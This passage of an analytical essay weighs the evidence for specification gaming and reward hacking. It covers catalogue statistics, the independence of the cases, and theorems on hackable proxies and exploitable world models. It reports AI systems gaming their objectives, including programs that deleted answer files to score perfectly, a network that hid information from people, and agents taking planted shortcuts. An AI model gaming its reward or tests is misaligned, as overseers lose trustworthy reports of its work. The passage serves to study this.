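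### Counting at a larger scale

Counting more episodes doesn't necessarily give a more reliable estimate of how often gaming occurs. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, analysed 15,247 training episodes, each a single attempt at a task from start to finish. They used 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated walking robots, and five learning algorithms. With ten random starts for each pairing of environment and algorithm, that makes 750 training runs, or about 20 episodes per run. Episodes from the same agent tend to resemble one another, so the study has far fewer than 15,247 independent trials.

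There were too many episodes to check by hand, so three experts labelled 2,156 of them. Shihab and colleagues used six automatic detectors to label the other 13,091, flagging an episode as hacking if at least three detectors agreed. On the expert-labelled episodes, 78.4% of those the detectors flagged were real cases, and the detectors caught 81.7% of the real cases. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that labelling episodes by detector agreement is circular, and they report accuracy only for the episodes the experts labelled.

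The circularity matters for a rate because several detectors respond to unusual behaviour in general. One flags improbable sequences of actions, which can be legitimate, as AlphaGo's Move 37 was. Another flags extreme scores. A third sets its threshold so that the strangest tenth of the episodes in its training data exceed it, whether or not they contain gaming. Three of the 15 environments were also built to elicit reward hacking, which would push up any overall rate.

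Comparisons within the data are more trustworthy, since a detector that makes similar errors everywhere can still reveal a difference. In controlled experiments, Shihab and colleagues found that the frequency of hacking depended strongly on how often the agent received a reward and how closely that reward matched the true objective. There may therefore be no single rate of gaming, only rates for particular kinds of objective. The rate also depends on the optimizer. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks for language-model agents and found rates from 20.8% to 76.1% depending on the model.

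### What the thesis needs a rate of

A rate also depends on what counts as a trial. Pan and colleagues count objectives in their headline result, Layzell counts runs, and Shihab and colleagues count episodes. The Lego arm is a case of gaming if the unit is a project, because the arm exploited a loophole in at least one draft of its reward, but it is a success if the unit is a finished policy. We need to count projects to learn whether a first draft is safe to use, and finished policies to learn whether testing works.

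None of this affects the claim that strong optimizers sometimes find loopholes, which the catalogues support with many examples. But adding another 60 entries would not show how often they do, because the new entries would have been selected in the same way.

The counts so far mostly measure how often an optimizer finds an exploit when one exists. *BAITBENCH* guarantees an exploit by planting it, and Pan and colleagues chose proxies they already knew were wrong. The frequency version of the argument also depends on the share of ordinary objectives that contain an exploit worth finding. Estimating that share would require taking objectives that engineers wrote for their own purposes, before anyone knew how training would turn out, and following all of them to the end of training.

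Counting can also reveal counterexamples to the universal version. The larger Riverraid networks that flew well and scored more points look like candidates. A defender can again answer that these networks were not strong enough, which is hard to dismiss given the agents that found the bug at the start of the level.

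## How independent of one another are the cases?

If three experiments exploit the same bug in the same simulator, a list will count them as three cases, but we learn little more from them than from one. The apparent variety of the cases is weaker evidence for the general thesis if many of them are near-copies, or if they share some other feature that could explain the gaming just as well.

### A tally of the list

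The counts below are for *Specification Gaming Examples*, the April 2024 archived copy of Krakovna's spreadsheet, which has 62 entries. It has no columns for algorithm, setting or laboratory, so counts of these are based on the entries' descriptions and listed authors and involve some judgement.

| Grouping | Number of entries |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | Reinforcement learning 30, evolutionary search 25, other 7 |
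| Setting | Atari games 11, other games 15, robots, creatures and vehicles (nearly all simulated) 21, physical circuits and small robots 4, other software 11 |
| Date of the cited source | 1980s 2, 1990s 8, 2000s 6, 2010s 44, 2020s 1, undated 1 |
| Laboratory | OpenAI or DeepMind at least 12 |
| Taken from Lehman and colleagues | 14 |

The 62 entries come from 52 original sources. Eight of those sources supply more than one entry, for a total of 18. Karl Sims's 1994 work on simulated creatures and a 2018 paper on learned rewards by Ibarz and colleagues supply three each. Lehman and colleagues also describe three cases that the spreadsheet credits to other people, so their collection covers 17 of the 62.

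An undated later copy, which circulates under the misleading title *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69 entries. It drops two of the earlier 62 and adds nine, six of them about language models. The additions hardly change the proportions.

The claim of diversity holds up well for algorithms, since neither of the two main families has a majority. It does less well for dates. The sources span almost four decades, but 32 of the 62 entries cite work from just three years, 2017 to 2019. (A few cases are older than their sources. One comes from a 1997 student competition in five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, where an evolved player won by making a move so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed. It counts here under 2018, when Lehman and colleagues published it.)

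### How cases come to resemble one another

Some cases are related by descent. Sims evolved creatures made of blocks, and his simulator calculated their movement in small time steps, using the simplest available method. The method worked for ordinary movement, but Lehman and colleagues explain that its errors added up when a creature moved very fast. Creatures that twitched small body parts gained energy from nowhere and sped through the water.

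Nick Cheney and colleagues later extended Sims's approach to soft-bodied creatures, using a simulator that took longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the floor during a long step before the simulator registered a collision, and the correcting force pushed them back up, so the creatures vibrated quickly across the ground. Krcah's toppling poles also came from research that built on Sims's. So five entries belong to one line of research, and three of them exploit a simulator's approximations of motion and contact.

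Benchmarks have a similar effect. Researchers test algorithms on Atari games partly because other researchers do, which makes scores comparable, so algorithms repeatedly search the same old programs for weaknesses. *Montezuma's Revenge* accounts for three entries and *Q\*bert* for two. Both *Q\*bert* exploits came from one evolutionary algorithm at the University of Freiburg. In one, the agent completed the first level in a particular sequence that made the platforms blink and points accumulate rapidly, which raised the best published score from around 24,000 to nearly a million.

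The researchers overlap too. Three people who co-wrote the DeepMind post by Krakovna and colleagues suggested seven of the entries, and one of them, Jan Leike, had co-written the papers behind four. This overlap doesn't make the cases less genuine, but people who work together tend to use the same tools, choose similar tasks and know which failures to look for.

Unrelated teams can also make the same mistake. In 1998 a simulated bicycle, rewarded for progress towards a goal and not penalized for moving away from it, learned to ride in circles. A football-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball learned to stay beside it and vibrate. In 2016 the racing boat learned to circle for bonus points. In all three cases, the designers added a shaping reward that the agent could collect repeatedly without getting closer to finishing the task.

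Andrew Ng and colleagues gave a remedy in 1999, in the same paper that reports the football example. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says how promising that state is. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount on later rewards. If γ is 1, every gain in potential on the way round a loop is matched by a loss, so riding in a circle earns nothing extra. With a smaller γ the extra rewards still add up, after discounting, to an amount that depends only on where the agent started. They can't make a worse policy look better. Krakovna and colleagues accordingly blame the boat's behaviour on a shaping reward that did not have this form.

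Three teams made the same mistake over 18 years, which suggests that it is easy to make. For the general thesis, though, the bicycle, the footballer and the boat count as one kind of loophole found three times, and designers have known how to close it since 1999. Number overflow is another repeated loophole, exploited by Feldt's brake programs in 1998 and by a simulated running robot called Half Cheetah in a 2021 paper.

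### What 62 related cases are worth

Statisticians have a standard way to discount for resemblance. Suppose that n results each have variance σ² and that every pair has correlation r. Here r would measure how far the outcome of one project with an imperfect objective predicts the outcome of another. It is 0 if the projects have nothing to do with each other and 1 if they always turn out alike. The variance of the average result is

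σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m fully independent results would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent results that would be equally informative:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 62 cases, a correlation of 0.1 gives an effective sample of about 8.7, and a correlation of 0.3 gives about 3.2. Adding more cases of the same sort barely helps, because the effective sample cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.1, 124 cases would be equivalent to about 9.3 independent ones.

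Nobody knows the value of r for gaming cases, and it can't be estimated from the spreadsheet, because estimating a correlation requires outcomes that vary and every case listed has the same outcome. The formula also assumes a sample that was not chosen by its outcome, as this one was. An effective sample size of 8.7 therefore shows only how much information a fair sample of 62 would lose because its cases resemble one another. It is not equivalent to nine randomly chosen projects that all ended in gaming.

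The assumption that every pair is equally related is also crude, since Sims's twitching swimmers have more in common with his other creatures than with a Roomba. A more generous calculation treats entries from the same source as perfect copies and all other entries as unrelated. The effective sample is then 62² divided by the sum of the squared number of entries from each source, which is 3,844/86, or about 45. Easily seen overlaps, such as Sims's three entries, therefore do little to weaken the argument. A modest resemblance among all the entries could reduce the figure to a handful, but counting entries by source wouldn't reveal it.

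### When does variety strengthen a case?

Philosophers of science have examined the intuition behind the appeal to diversity. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, state it as the view that, other things being equal, evidence from independent lines of investigation confirms a hypothesis more than repetitions of similar studies do. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed, in work from 2002 and 2003, that this view can fail.

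Their model concerns sources that may be unreliable. In a simplified version, a reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one gives positive reports at random, whatever the truth is. Suppose a source has a 20% chance of being reliable, an unreliable source gives a positive report 20% of the time, and the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%. Two positive reports from two independent sources raise that probability to about 84%, while two from a single source raise it to about 88%. The single source raises it more because an unreliable source would rarely give two positive reports in a row, so the repeated result is evidence that the source is reliable.

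Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable sources are often biased instead of random. A thermometer that reads too high, for example, will do so every time. If an unreliable source always gives the same answer, a second report from it adds nothing. With the numbers above, two reports from a single source raise the probability of the hypothesis to only 69%, while reports from two independent sources still raise it to 84%. Varied evidence then gives more support, at least when sources are either fully independent or fully dependent. Claveau found that this result needs qualifying when sources are only partly independent.

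Later results have been mixed. Claveau and Grenier found that the thesis can fail no matter how likely the sources are to be unreliable, and they conclude that it is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Osimani and Landes, in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, allow for both random error and systematic bias. The thesis also fails in their model, but under a considerably smaller range of conditions.

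The gaming lists resemble Claveau's biased thermometer much more than a random source. The spreadsheet includes only gamed projects, so every entry would be positive whether gaming is common or rare. In Claveau's model, a second source helps because it may not share the first one's bias. But the spreadsheet's entries all passed through the same filter, so they share a bias however much their algorithms differ.

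Varied evidence can still be useful when its sources are not statistically independent. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), Jonah Schupbach argues that a new piece of evidence is different in the way that matters if it rules out a rival explanation that the earlier evidence had not. When the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen particles jiggling in water in 1827, one explanation was that they were alive. Testing more kinds of pollen would not have ruled this out, but Brown found that powdered rock jiggled in the same way, which did.

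In 1993, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized the biologist Richard Levins, who had argued that a result deserves trust if several simplified models with different assumptions all lead to it. They argued that the models may agree because of something they have in common, which need not be true of the world. The same doubt applies to experiments. If 47 of 62 cases come from games or from robots, creatures and vehicles that are nearly all simulated, their agreement could reflect what games and simulations are like.

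Schupbach's standard gives proponents of the general thesis more support than a count of the cases would, and Orzack and Sober's warning helps locate the gaps in that support. We should therefore check which rival explanations the listed cases eliminate and which remain.

### How broad the record is

The 30 entries from reinforcement learning show that gaming is not just a quirk of evolutionary search, but it might still happen only in systems that learn by trial and error over many attempts. The seven entries in the "other" category are the main evidence against this. Three of them concern PlayFun, a program by Tom Murphy that plays old Nintendo games by looking ahead for button presses that raise certain numbers in the game's memory. In Tetris it paused the game just before losing and left it paused. Another entry is CycleGAN, a neural network that turned aerial photographs into street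 maps and back. It was trained to recover the original photograph, and it hid the necessary details in the map in a form that people could not see. The later copy of the list adds a search for medical molecules by Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of the score to decide what to try next. The search found molecules that scored well but were unrealistic.

The oldest entries are about Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University around 1980. Eurisko used heuristics, rules of thumb about which lines of search are worth pursuing, and could invent new ones and revise old ones. Lenat (1983) applied it to eight subjects, including number theory and the design of three-dimensional computer chips. It became famous through the Trillion Credit Squadron version of Traveller, a war game in which players spend an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet. There are far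 too many possible fleets to test one by one. In 1981 a fleet designed with Eurisko easily won the tournament, as George Johnson recounted in the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer With a Mind of Its Own* (1984). Krakovna's spreadsheet attributes the program's success to loopholes in the rules, such as spending the money on a huge number of stationary, defenceless ships.

Eurisko is valuable to the argument because it adds a third kind of algorithm and another decade, but its fleet is doubtful evidence. Lenat wanted a fleet that would win under the rules, and he got one. The fleet may have thwarted the organizers' intentions, but they did not set Eurisko's goal. The later copy of the list makes the case fit by giving the intended goal as winning within the "spirit of the game". It is also unclear how much of the fleet was the program's work. Johnson writes that Eurisko had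 "some help from its inventor", and *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%.

The other Eurisko entry is a much better example. The program gave every concept a "worth", and heuristics gained credit for the valuable concepts they had created. One heuristic rose to the top by finding concepts of high worth and adding its own name as their author. No one could have wanted that, and it has nothing to do with simulated physics or video games. It looks much like the programs GenProg evolved three decades later, one of which deleted the files containing the correct answers, giving itself and every other candidate a perfect score.

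Simulator bugs don't account for the cases either, though that explanation comes closer. About a third of the entries exploit a bug in a simulator, a game or other software, but the boat, the bicycle and the footballer didn't need one. Four entries clearly involve physical hardware: Layzell's radio, the Roomba, a Lego robot that followed a line by reversing along the straight part, and a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved in the 1990s to tell two tones apart.

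Only four entries in the spreadsheet suggest that gaming extends beyond software, and one of them, Thompson's circuit, is debatable. After 5,000 generations the circuit separated the tones perfectly, but it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory. It also got worse when Thompson disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit, apparently because they influenced it electromagnetically. The spreadsheet lists it as specification gaming. Lehman and colleagues include it among solutions that exceeded expectations, and it did do the job it was evolved to do, though only at that temperature.

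### What nearly all the cases share

Some features hardly vary across the list, most obviously automatic scoring. In almost every entry, a program scores each attempt with a single number, and nobody has to look at what the optimizer did. Six entries, including the robot hand, involve rewards learned from human judgements, but even there a trained model assigned the rewards between human judgements.

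Trials were also fast and low-risk. A simulated creature can fail thousands of times in a day without hurting anyone, and Layzell could test his physical circuits quickly too. Finally, the worlds were small and closed. A game or simulator has fixed rules, so an exploit that works today will still work tomorrow.

These features could well explain part of the pattern. Suppose an optimizer tries an odd movement that happens to trigger a bug. If scoring is automatic and trials are quick, the search can repeat and refine that movement thousands of times before a person watches it. If every trial took a week and ended with an engineer inspecting the result, the engineer would probably reject the movement the first time. On this account, gaming requires fast, unsupervised repetition in a world where the same trick works reliably. Optimization is still part of the cause, but strong optimization of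 an imperfect objective would not be enough by itself. The list is not enough to decide between this explanation and the general thesis, because both predict every case on it.

The researchers also did not write the objectives in the Atari games, but used a score that a games company had devised to entertain people. Krakovna and colleagues point out that when Atari games serve as a benchmark for learning algorithms, it does not matter whether an agent uses a loophole, and that gaming is even a good sign from this point of view. The later copy of the list gives the intended goal for one of the *Q\*bert* exploits as playing "in a human-like manner", but a benchmark that ranks algorithms by score does not measure that. In one of the *Montezuma's Revenge* cases, an agent makes a key reappear, which according to the spreadsheet may be a deliberate feature of the game. The 11 Atari entries are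 therefore weaker evidence about what happens when engineers try to write down what they want.

Three entries have no written objective. They come from artificial-life simulations, where digital organisms compete for resources and whatever reproduces survives. In one of them, a species lived mostly by mating and eating its own young, since giving birth used no energy. The organisms weren't maximizing a proxy for anyone's goal, so this only loosely counts as a failure of specification.

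Proponents answer the complaint about closed worlds by arguing that the real world offers an optimizer things a simulation would leave out, as it did with the evolved radio, so a system working there should have more loopholes available. This is a convincing argument that more loopholes exist, but a less convincing one that an optimizer will find them, because failed attempts in most real projects are slow, expensive and visible to other people. Layzell's search had both a physical world to exploit and a trial every few milliseconds.

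The cases in the spreadsheet make it very unlikely that gaming is limited to one algorithm, one laboratory or one badly written simulator. To separate the effect of optimization from the effects of automatic scoring and quick, easy trials, we would need cases in which strong optimizers work slowly and openly, watched by people who can reject a high-scoring result. Organizations that chase targets come closer to this than any case in the spreadsheet.

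## Is it proven that an imperfect objective can be gamed?

Unlike a list of cases, which can only describe optimizers that somebody has built, a theorem covers every optimizer and objective that meet its conditions. Since 2020, researchers have proved several results about imperfect objectives that a proponent of the general thesis can cite alongside the cases. The best known comes close to showing that every imperfect proxy has a loophole. But it relies on a very strict definition, and much of the disagreement about what the theorems show is about that definition.

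### The cleaning robot

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, wanted to know when it is safe to optimize a proxy. They began with an easier question: could a change that improves a policy according to the proxy ever make it worse according to the true reward? Write J(A) for the total reward that policy A can expect. A proxy and a true reward form a *hackable pair* if there are two available policies, A and B, such that

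J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) < J_true(B).

A proxy reward and a true reward form an unhackable pair if they never rank two available policies in opposite orders. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may score two policies equally even when the true reward ranks one above the other.

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It can clean or skip each room, so there are eight possible policies. A list of three numbers gives the reward for cleaning each room. Suppose the owner values the rooms equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1], but the robot gets the proxy [1, 1, 0], which gives no reward for the kitchen. This pair is unhackable, because a policy that scores higher than another on the proxy never scores lower on the true reward. The higher-scoring policy must clean at least one more room out of the attic and bedroom, and skipping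 the kitchen can at most cancel that gain.

The proxy [1, 0, 0], which rewards only the attic, is hackable. It scores cleaning only the attic at 1 and cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen at 0, while the owner values those outcomes at 1 and 2. A proxy that includes every room can also be hackable if its weights are wrong. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, the proxy [1, 1, 1] is safe. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though the owner values them at only 2.5. As a rough rule, Skalse and colleagues suggest that a designer can leave things out if all of them together matter less than any single thing the proxy includes.

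Training on a hackable proxy does not always lower the true reward. If an idle robot is trained on [1, 0, 0], which rewards cleaning only the attic, it will learn to clean the attic, and the house will be cleaner than before. The true reward falls only if the robot already cleaned the bedroom and kitchen and training makes it switch to the attic alone. An unhackable proxy does not guarantee a good result either, because a robot trained on [1, 1, 0], which rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom, can get the top score and never clean the kitchen.

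### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is safe only because the robot must either always clean a room or never clean it. If the robot could also clean a room some of the time, the proxy would be hackable, even with both rewards unchanged. For example, one policy could clean only the attic every day, while another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten. The proxy gives the first policy 1 point a day and the second 0.9, but the owner values them at 1 and 1.9.

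Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this result. A reward is *trivial* if it gives every available policy the same value, and two rewards are *equivalent* if they rank the available policies identically. A set of policies *contains an open set* if it includes at least one policy along with every slight variation of that policy's action probabilities. The theorem is that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on a set containing an open set must be equivalent. So if a proxy gives any two policies in such a set different values, it must either rank every policy in the set as the designer would or be hackable.

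The proof depends on the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum. Let F(s, a) be the number of times a policy can expect to take action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. Then

J = the sum, over all states and actions, of R(s, a) × F(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for that action in that state. These visit counts can serve as coordinates, so that each policy is a point in space. A reward function then defines a slope, and because the sum is linear, the slope is the same everywhere. If two rewards slope in different directions, some direction is uphill for one and downhill for the other.

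For the robot, the visit counts are how often it cleans each room. If it cleans every room half the time, it earns 1 by the proxy [1, 1, 0] and 1.5 by the true reward. If it increases the attic to 60% and cuts the kitchen to 30%, the proxy rises to 1.1 and the true reward falls to 1.4. Changes like this are always possible when the robot can vary its behaviour slightly in every direction. If it must clean each room either always or never, it can only add or drop whole rooms, and no such change raises this proxy while lowering the true reward.

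Tasks with many steps need an extra lemma, because the same overall action probabilities can produce different visit counts. For example, in a hallway, a robot that tosses a coin once and keeps walking in that direction visits different places from one that tosses a coin at every step. Skalse and colleagues prove that slight variations in action probabilities still change the visit counts in every direction the environment allows, so the argument also holds for these tasks.

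Equivalent rewards can have different formulas. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, and so does adding shaping rewards of the form that Ng and colleagues recommended in 1999. The theorem still applies if a designer considers only policies within any fixed margin of the best score, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets contain open sets.

This is strong support for the idea that imperfect objectives have gaps whatever the domain or the designer. However, the theorem does not measure how large the gap is. Suppose the proxy is [1, 1, 1.01], which gives the kitchen 1% too much weight. A robot that cleans only the kitchen on 995 days out of 1,000 scores an average of about 1.005 points a day, while one that cleans only the attic every day scores 1. The owner prefers the second robot by 0.005, so the proxy is hackable. Yet no change that raises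 the proxy score can reduce the cleaning by more than a hundredth of a room per day. The policy with the highest score cleans the whole house every day, so stronger optimization of this hackable proxy leads to exactly what the owner wanted.

Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition is symmetric, so it also counts cases where the proxy fails to reward excellent behaviour. By that standard, a dishwashing objective is flawed because it doesn't reward solving climate change, which an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to do. They suggest that later work should weight each disagreement between the proxy and the true objective by the chance that optimization will encounter it. That chance depends on which behaviours a search can reach, and the theorem makes no assumptions about this.

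They still conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". But as the 1% error shows, a hackable reward isn't necessarily unsafe to optimize, unless "safely" means with a guarantee that no step towards a higher score will ever do harm. Their advice to test a trained policy before using it is sensible on either reading of "safely".

### When only a few policies are available

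Theorem 2 is more encouraging. When the set of available policies is finite, every true reward has at least one non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. If we gradually change the true reward into its opposite, every preference must reverse at some point, and two policies must tie just before they swap places. Stopping at the first tie gives us a proxy that has lost a distinction without reversing any.

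The published theorem needs one more condition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds. The policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. If they do, all the policies become tied at the same moment as the reward is altered, and the altered reward is trivial. The simplest exception is a set of two policies, A and B. If A scores higher than B under the true reward, a proxy that also ranks A higher is equivalent, one that ranks B higher is hackable, and one that scores them equally is trivial. Most finite sets of policies satisfy the extra condition.

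A computer stores numbers with finite precision, so every policy it runs comes from a finite set. The theorem therefore guarantees that some safe proxy exists, but the designer may have chosen an unsafe one. Safe proxies also become harder to find as the number of policies grows. For example, the robot's proxy [1, 1, 0] is safe with the original 8 policies, but not with the 27 available once the robot can also clean a room half the time.

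### Faulty simulators

So far, only the reward has been wrong. In several classical cases, such as Sims's swimming creatures, the fault was in the simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory to such faults. A *world model* predicts what each action will lead to, and two world models are *exploitable* if, under the same reward, they rank two available policies in opposite orders. Every pair of non-trivial, non-equivalent models is exploitable on any policy set that contains an open set.

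The proof by Skalse and colleagues doesn't carry over, because expected reward is not a linear function of the model. An error in predicting one step changes the predictions for all the steps after it. The new proof compares the slopes of expected reward under the two models at each policy. If the slopes differ in direction anywhere, some small change to the policy improves it under one model and worsens it under the other. Otherwise, the models rank all policies identically. This argument also covers two rewards in the same environment, so Theorem 1 is a special case.

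Theorem 2 has no counterpart for world models. In the paper's counterexample, an agent moves between two states and earns a point whenever it takes the right action for its current state. It has three policies: one is right in both states, one in a single state and one in neither. Whatever a model predicts about movement between the states, it ranks the first policy highest and the last lowest. A counterpart to Theorem 2 would guarantee a model that ranks the three policies differently without reversing any pair, but no such model exists because every model gives the same ranking. A simulator's mistakes about movement therefore could not mislead anyone in this example, although the paper presents the result as bad news. It remains an open question which finite sets of policies do allow a safe but different model.

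The paper also proves a positive result, for cases where small disagreements don't matter. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probability of any outcome, over all states and actions, and let ε be the disagreement that the designer can tolerate. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter when γ is the discount on later rewards. As long as the effective horizon is no greater than

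H = (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2,

the model and reality can't disagree about two policies by more than ε each.

For example, suppose the model's probabilities are wrong by at most one percentage point (δ = 0.01) and the designer tolerates a disagreement worth one step's maximum reward (ε = 1). Then H = 11, so planning about 11 steps ahead is safe. Planning 101 steps ahead, roughly ten times as far, with the same tolerance requires a model a hundred times as accurate (δ = 0.0001).

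Within the safe horizon, the proof limits the simulator's error about any single policy to ε, so the policy that looks best in the simulator is at most 2ε worse than the truly best one. This rules out a large real loss even when the two policies nearly tie in the simulator, a case the definition alone leaves open because it requires both disagreements to exceed ε. The bound holds however thoroughly the optimizer searches, so with these imperfect simulators even unlimited optimization can do only limited harm.

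The guarantee would not have helped with the classical simulator bugs, though. δ measures the worst error anywhere, so a single glitch that makes the simulator assign probability 1 to an impossible outcome raises δ to 1. The safe horizon then shrinks to 1 + ε steps, even if the simulator is perfect everywhere else.

### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) contains a theorem that comes closer to the universal version of the thesis, because it concerns where optimization ends up. In the paper's model, a person always wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and the optimizer keeps changing the world until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

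They illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

Suppose each attribute starts at 4, for a total of 16. The system can at first raise revenue and engagement to about 5.8 each without reducing the other two, which brings the total to 19.7. After that, it can improve the proxy only by taking resources from diversity and well-being. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at zero, for a total of 14.1, which is worse than where it started.

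In this example the loss is limited, because pushing a neglected attribute below zero frees no further resources. The theorem covers cases without that limit. It assumes that lowering one attribute always frees resources for another, and that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under these assumptions, complete optimization of the proxy drives utility below any given level, provided that some neglected attribute can fall far enough. This is true of every optimization algorithm, because the theorem describes only the end point. An optimizer that stops early may leave the person better off, as the recommendation system would have done if it had stopped at 19.7.

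Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a precise version of Russell's remark about neglected variables. Their theorem requires the same kind of trade-off as the workshop example, so it doesn't apply to the cleaning robot, since cleaning the attic takes nothing away from the kitchen.

The same paper proves that optimizing an incomplete proxy can help. If the system keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting level, and the proxy values the others as the person does, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Utility also improves at each stage if the person regularly updates the proxy to include the attributes that currently matter most, as long as the system wastes no resources and doesn't change the world too quickly for the person to react. The proof of harm assumes that nobody revises the proxy, but people did revise the objectives in many of the classical cases.

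### Neglect as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, a preprint, make a broader claim. They argue that reward hacking is a structural consequence of evaluation itself, whatever the training method, and they rest this on five axioms:

- The output of a task has at least two qualities that matter.
- The evaluation has fewer dimensions than the output has qualities.
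- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has limited resources.
- Tools interact, so the number of relevant qualities grows roughly with the square of the number of tools.

The main result uses the first four. It adapts a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang prove that an agent puts less than the ideal effort into unmeasured qualities, and that the overall outcome is worse.

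The proof also needs an assumption that isn't among the axioms. It treats the agent as maximizing a weighted sum of the qualities. If a quality is worth w to the designer and earns a weight of r in the evaluation, the agent gives it the weight

λr + (1 − λ)w

when the evaluation measures it, and (1 − λ)w when it doesn't. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the *alignment gap*, the extent to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour instead of the designer's actual goal.

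For example, suppose a writing assistant divides 100 units of effort between style, which the evaluation measures, and accuracy, which it doesn't. Both matter equally, and each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split is 50/50. If λ is 0.5 and r and w are both 1, the assistant spends 80 units on style and 20 on accuracy, and total quality falls from 14.1 to 13.4, a loss of about 5%.

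The conclusion follows almost immediately from those weights, because under them the agent already undervalues whatever the evaluation leaves out. But the axioms don't imply those weights. A teacher who gives an essay one mark out of 100 reduces many qualities to a single number, which satisfies the axiom about evaluation, yet the mark can depend on all of them. If it weighted each quality correctly, maximizing it would cause no distortion. Wang and Huang consider the objection that one overall score could cover everything, and reply that a single number carries only one dimension of information. That is true, but one dimension is enough if the number weights every quality correctly. The proof requires the evaluation to give some qualities no weight, which is common but not inevitable.

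Even where the result holds, under-investment is usually not gaming in the ordinary sense. By Krakovna's standard, a stylish but under-researched essay is suboptimal but not a hack, because its marks for style were deserved. Feldt's brake programs, by contrast, scored well because of a bug. Under-investment comes closer to gaming when an agent puts no effort into an unmeasured quality, which can happen in the model if the first units of effort on that quality achieve too little. GenProg's sorting program did something similar when it returned an empty list.

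The axiom about tools also supports the claim that evaluation will cover a shrinking share of what matters as agents gain tools. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 relevant qualities and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluation that covers five qualities per tool would cover at most 91% of them with 10 tools and at most 10% with 100. But this calculation counts every interaction equally, and many may hardly matter. Wang and Huang also suggest that a sufficiently capable agent will begin to undermine the evaluation itself, but they label this a conjecture because their proof is incomplete.

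### Worse than what?

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call Skalse and colleagues' definition "clearly too restrictive", since almost no realistic proxy counts as unhackable under it. They want a definition of hacking to apply only to proxies that were reasonable to begin with, because maximizing the opposite of the true reward will unsurprisingly end badly. They also want it to set a threshold for failure, so that a mediocre result doesn't count as hacking.

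They meet both requirements with a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic task. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. It is hackable if a policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the motorway task from Pan and colleagues, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated when people drive normally. It is also hackable because optimizing it leaves cars stranded on the slip road.

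The cleaning robot example shows how much the choice of definition matters. The table compares three proxies for the true reward [1, 1, 1]. The base policy in the last column cleans each room half the time, which is worth 1.5 to the owner.

| Proxy | Can the rankings conflict if rooms are cleaned always or never? | Can they conflict if rooms are cleaned some of the time? | Can an optimal policy be worse than the base policy? |
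|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 0] | No | Yes | No |
| [1, 0, 0] | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| [1, 1, 1.01] | No | Yes | No |

The middle column, which corresponds to Theorem 1, marks all three proxies as hackable, including the one whose only optimal policy is to clean the whole house. The last column shows which proxies could make the owner worse off, but this depends on the base policy. If the base policy already cleans each room nine days out of ten, which is worth 2.7, the proxy [1, 1, 0] becomes hackable, because an optimal policy for that proxy may skip the kitchen and be worth only 2.

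Laidlaw and colleagues found that the true reward fell below the base policy's in all five environments they tried. But they chose these environments as examples of reward hacking, so the results confirm that their definition captures recognized cases and don't show how often harder optimization ends this way. Some of the losses were large, and in the traffic task the true reward (the negative of commuting time) was about 25 times worse than under the base policy.

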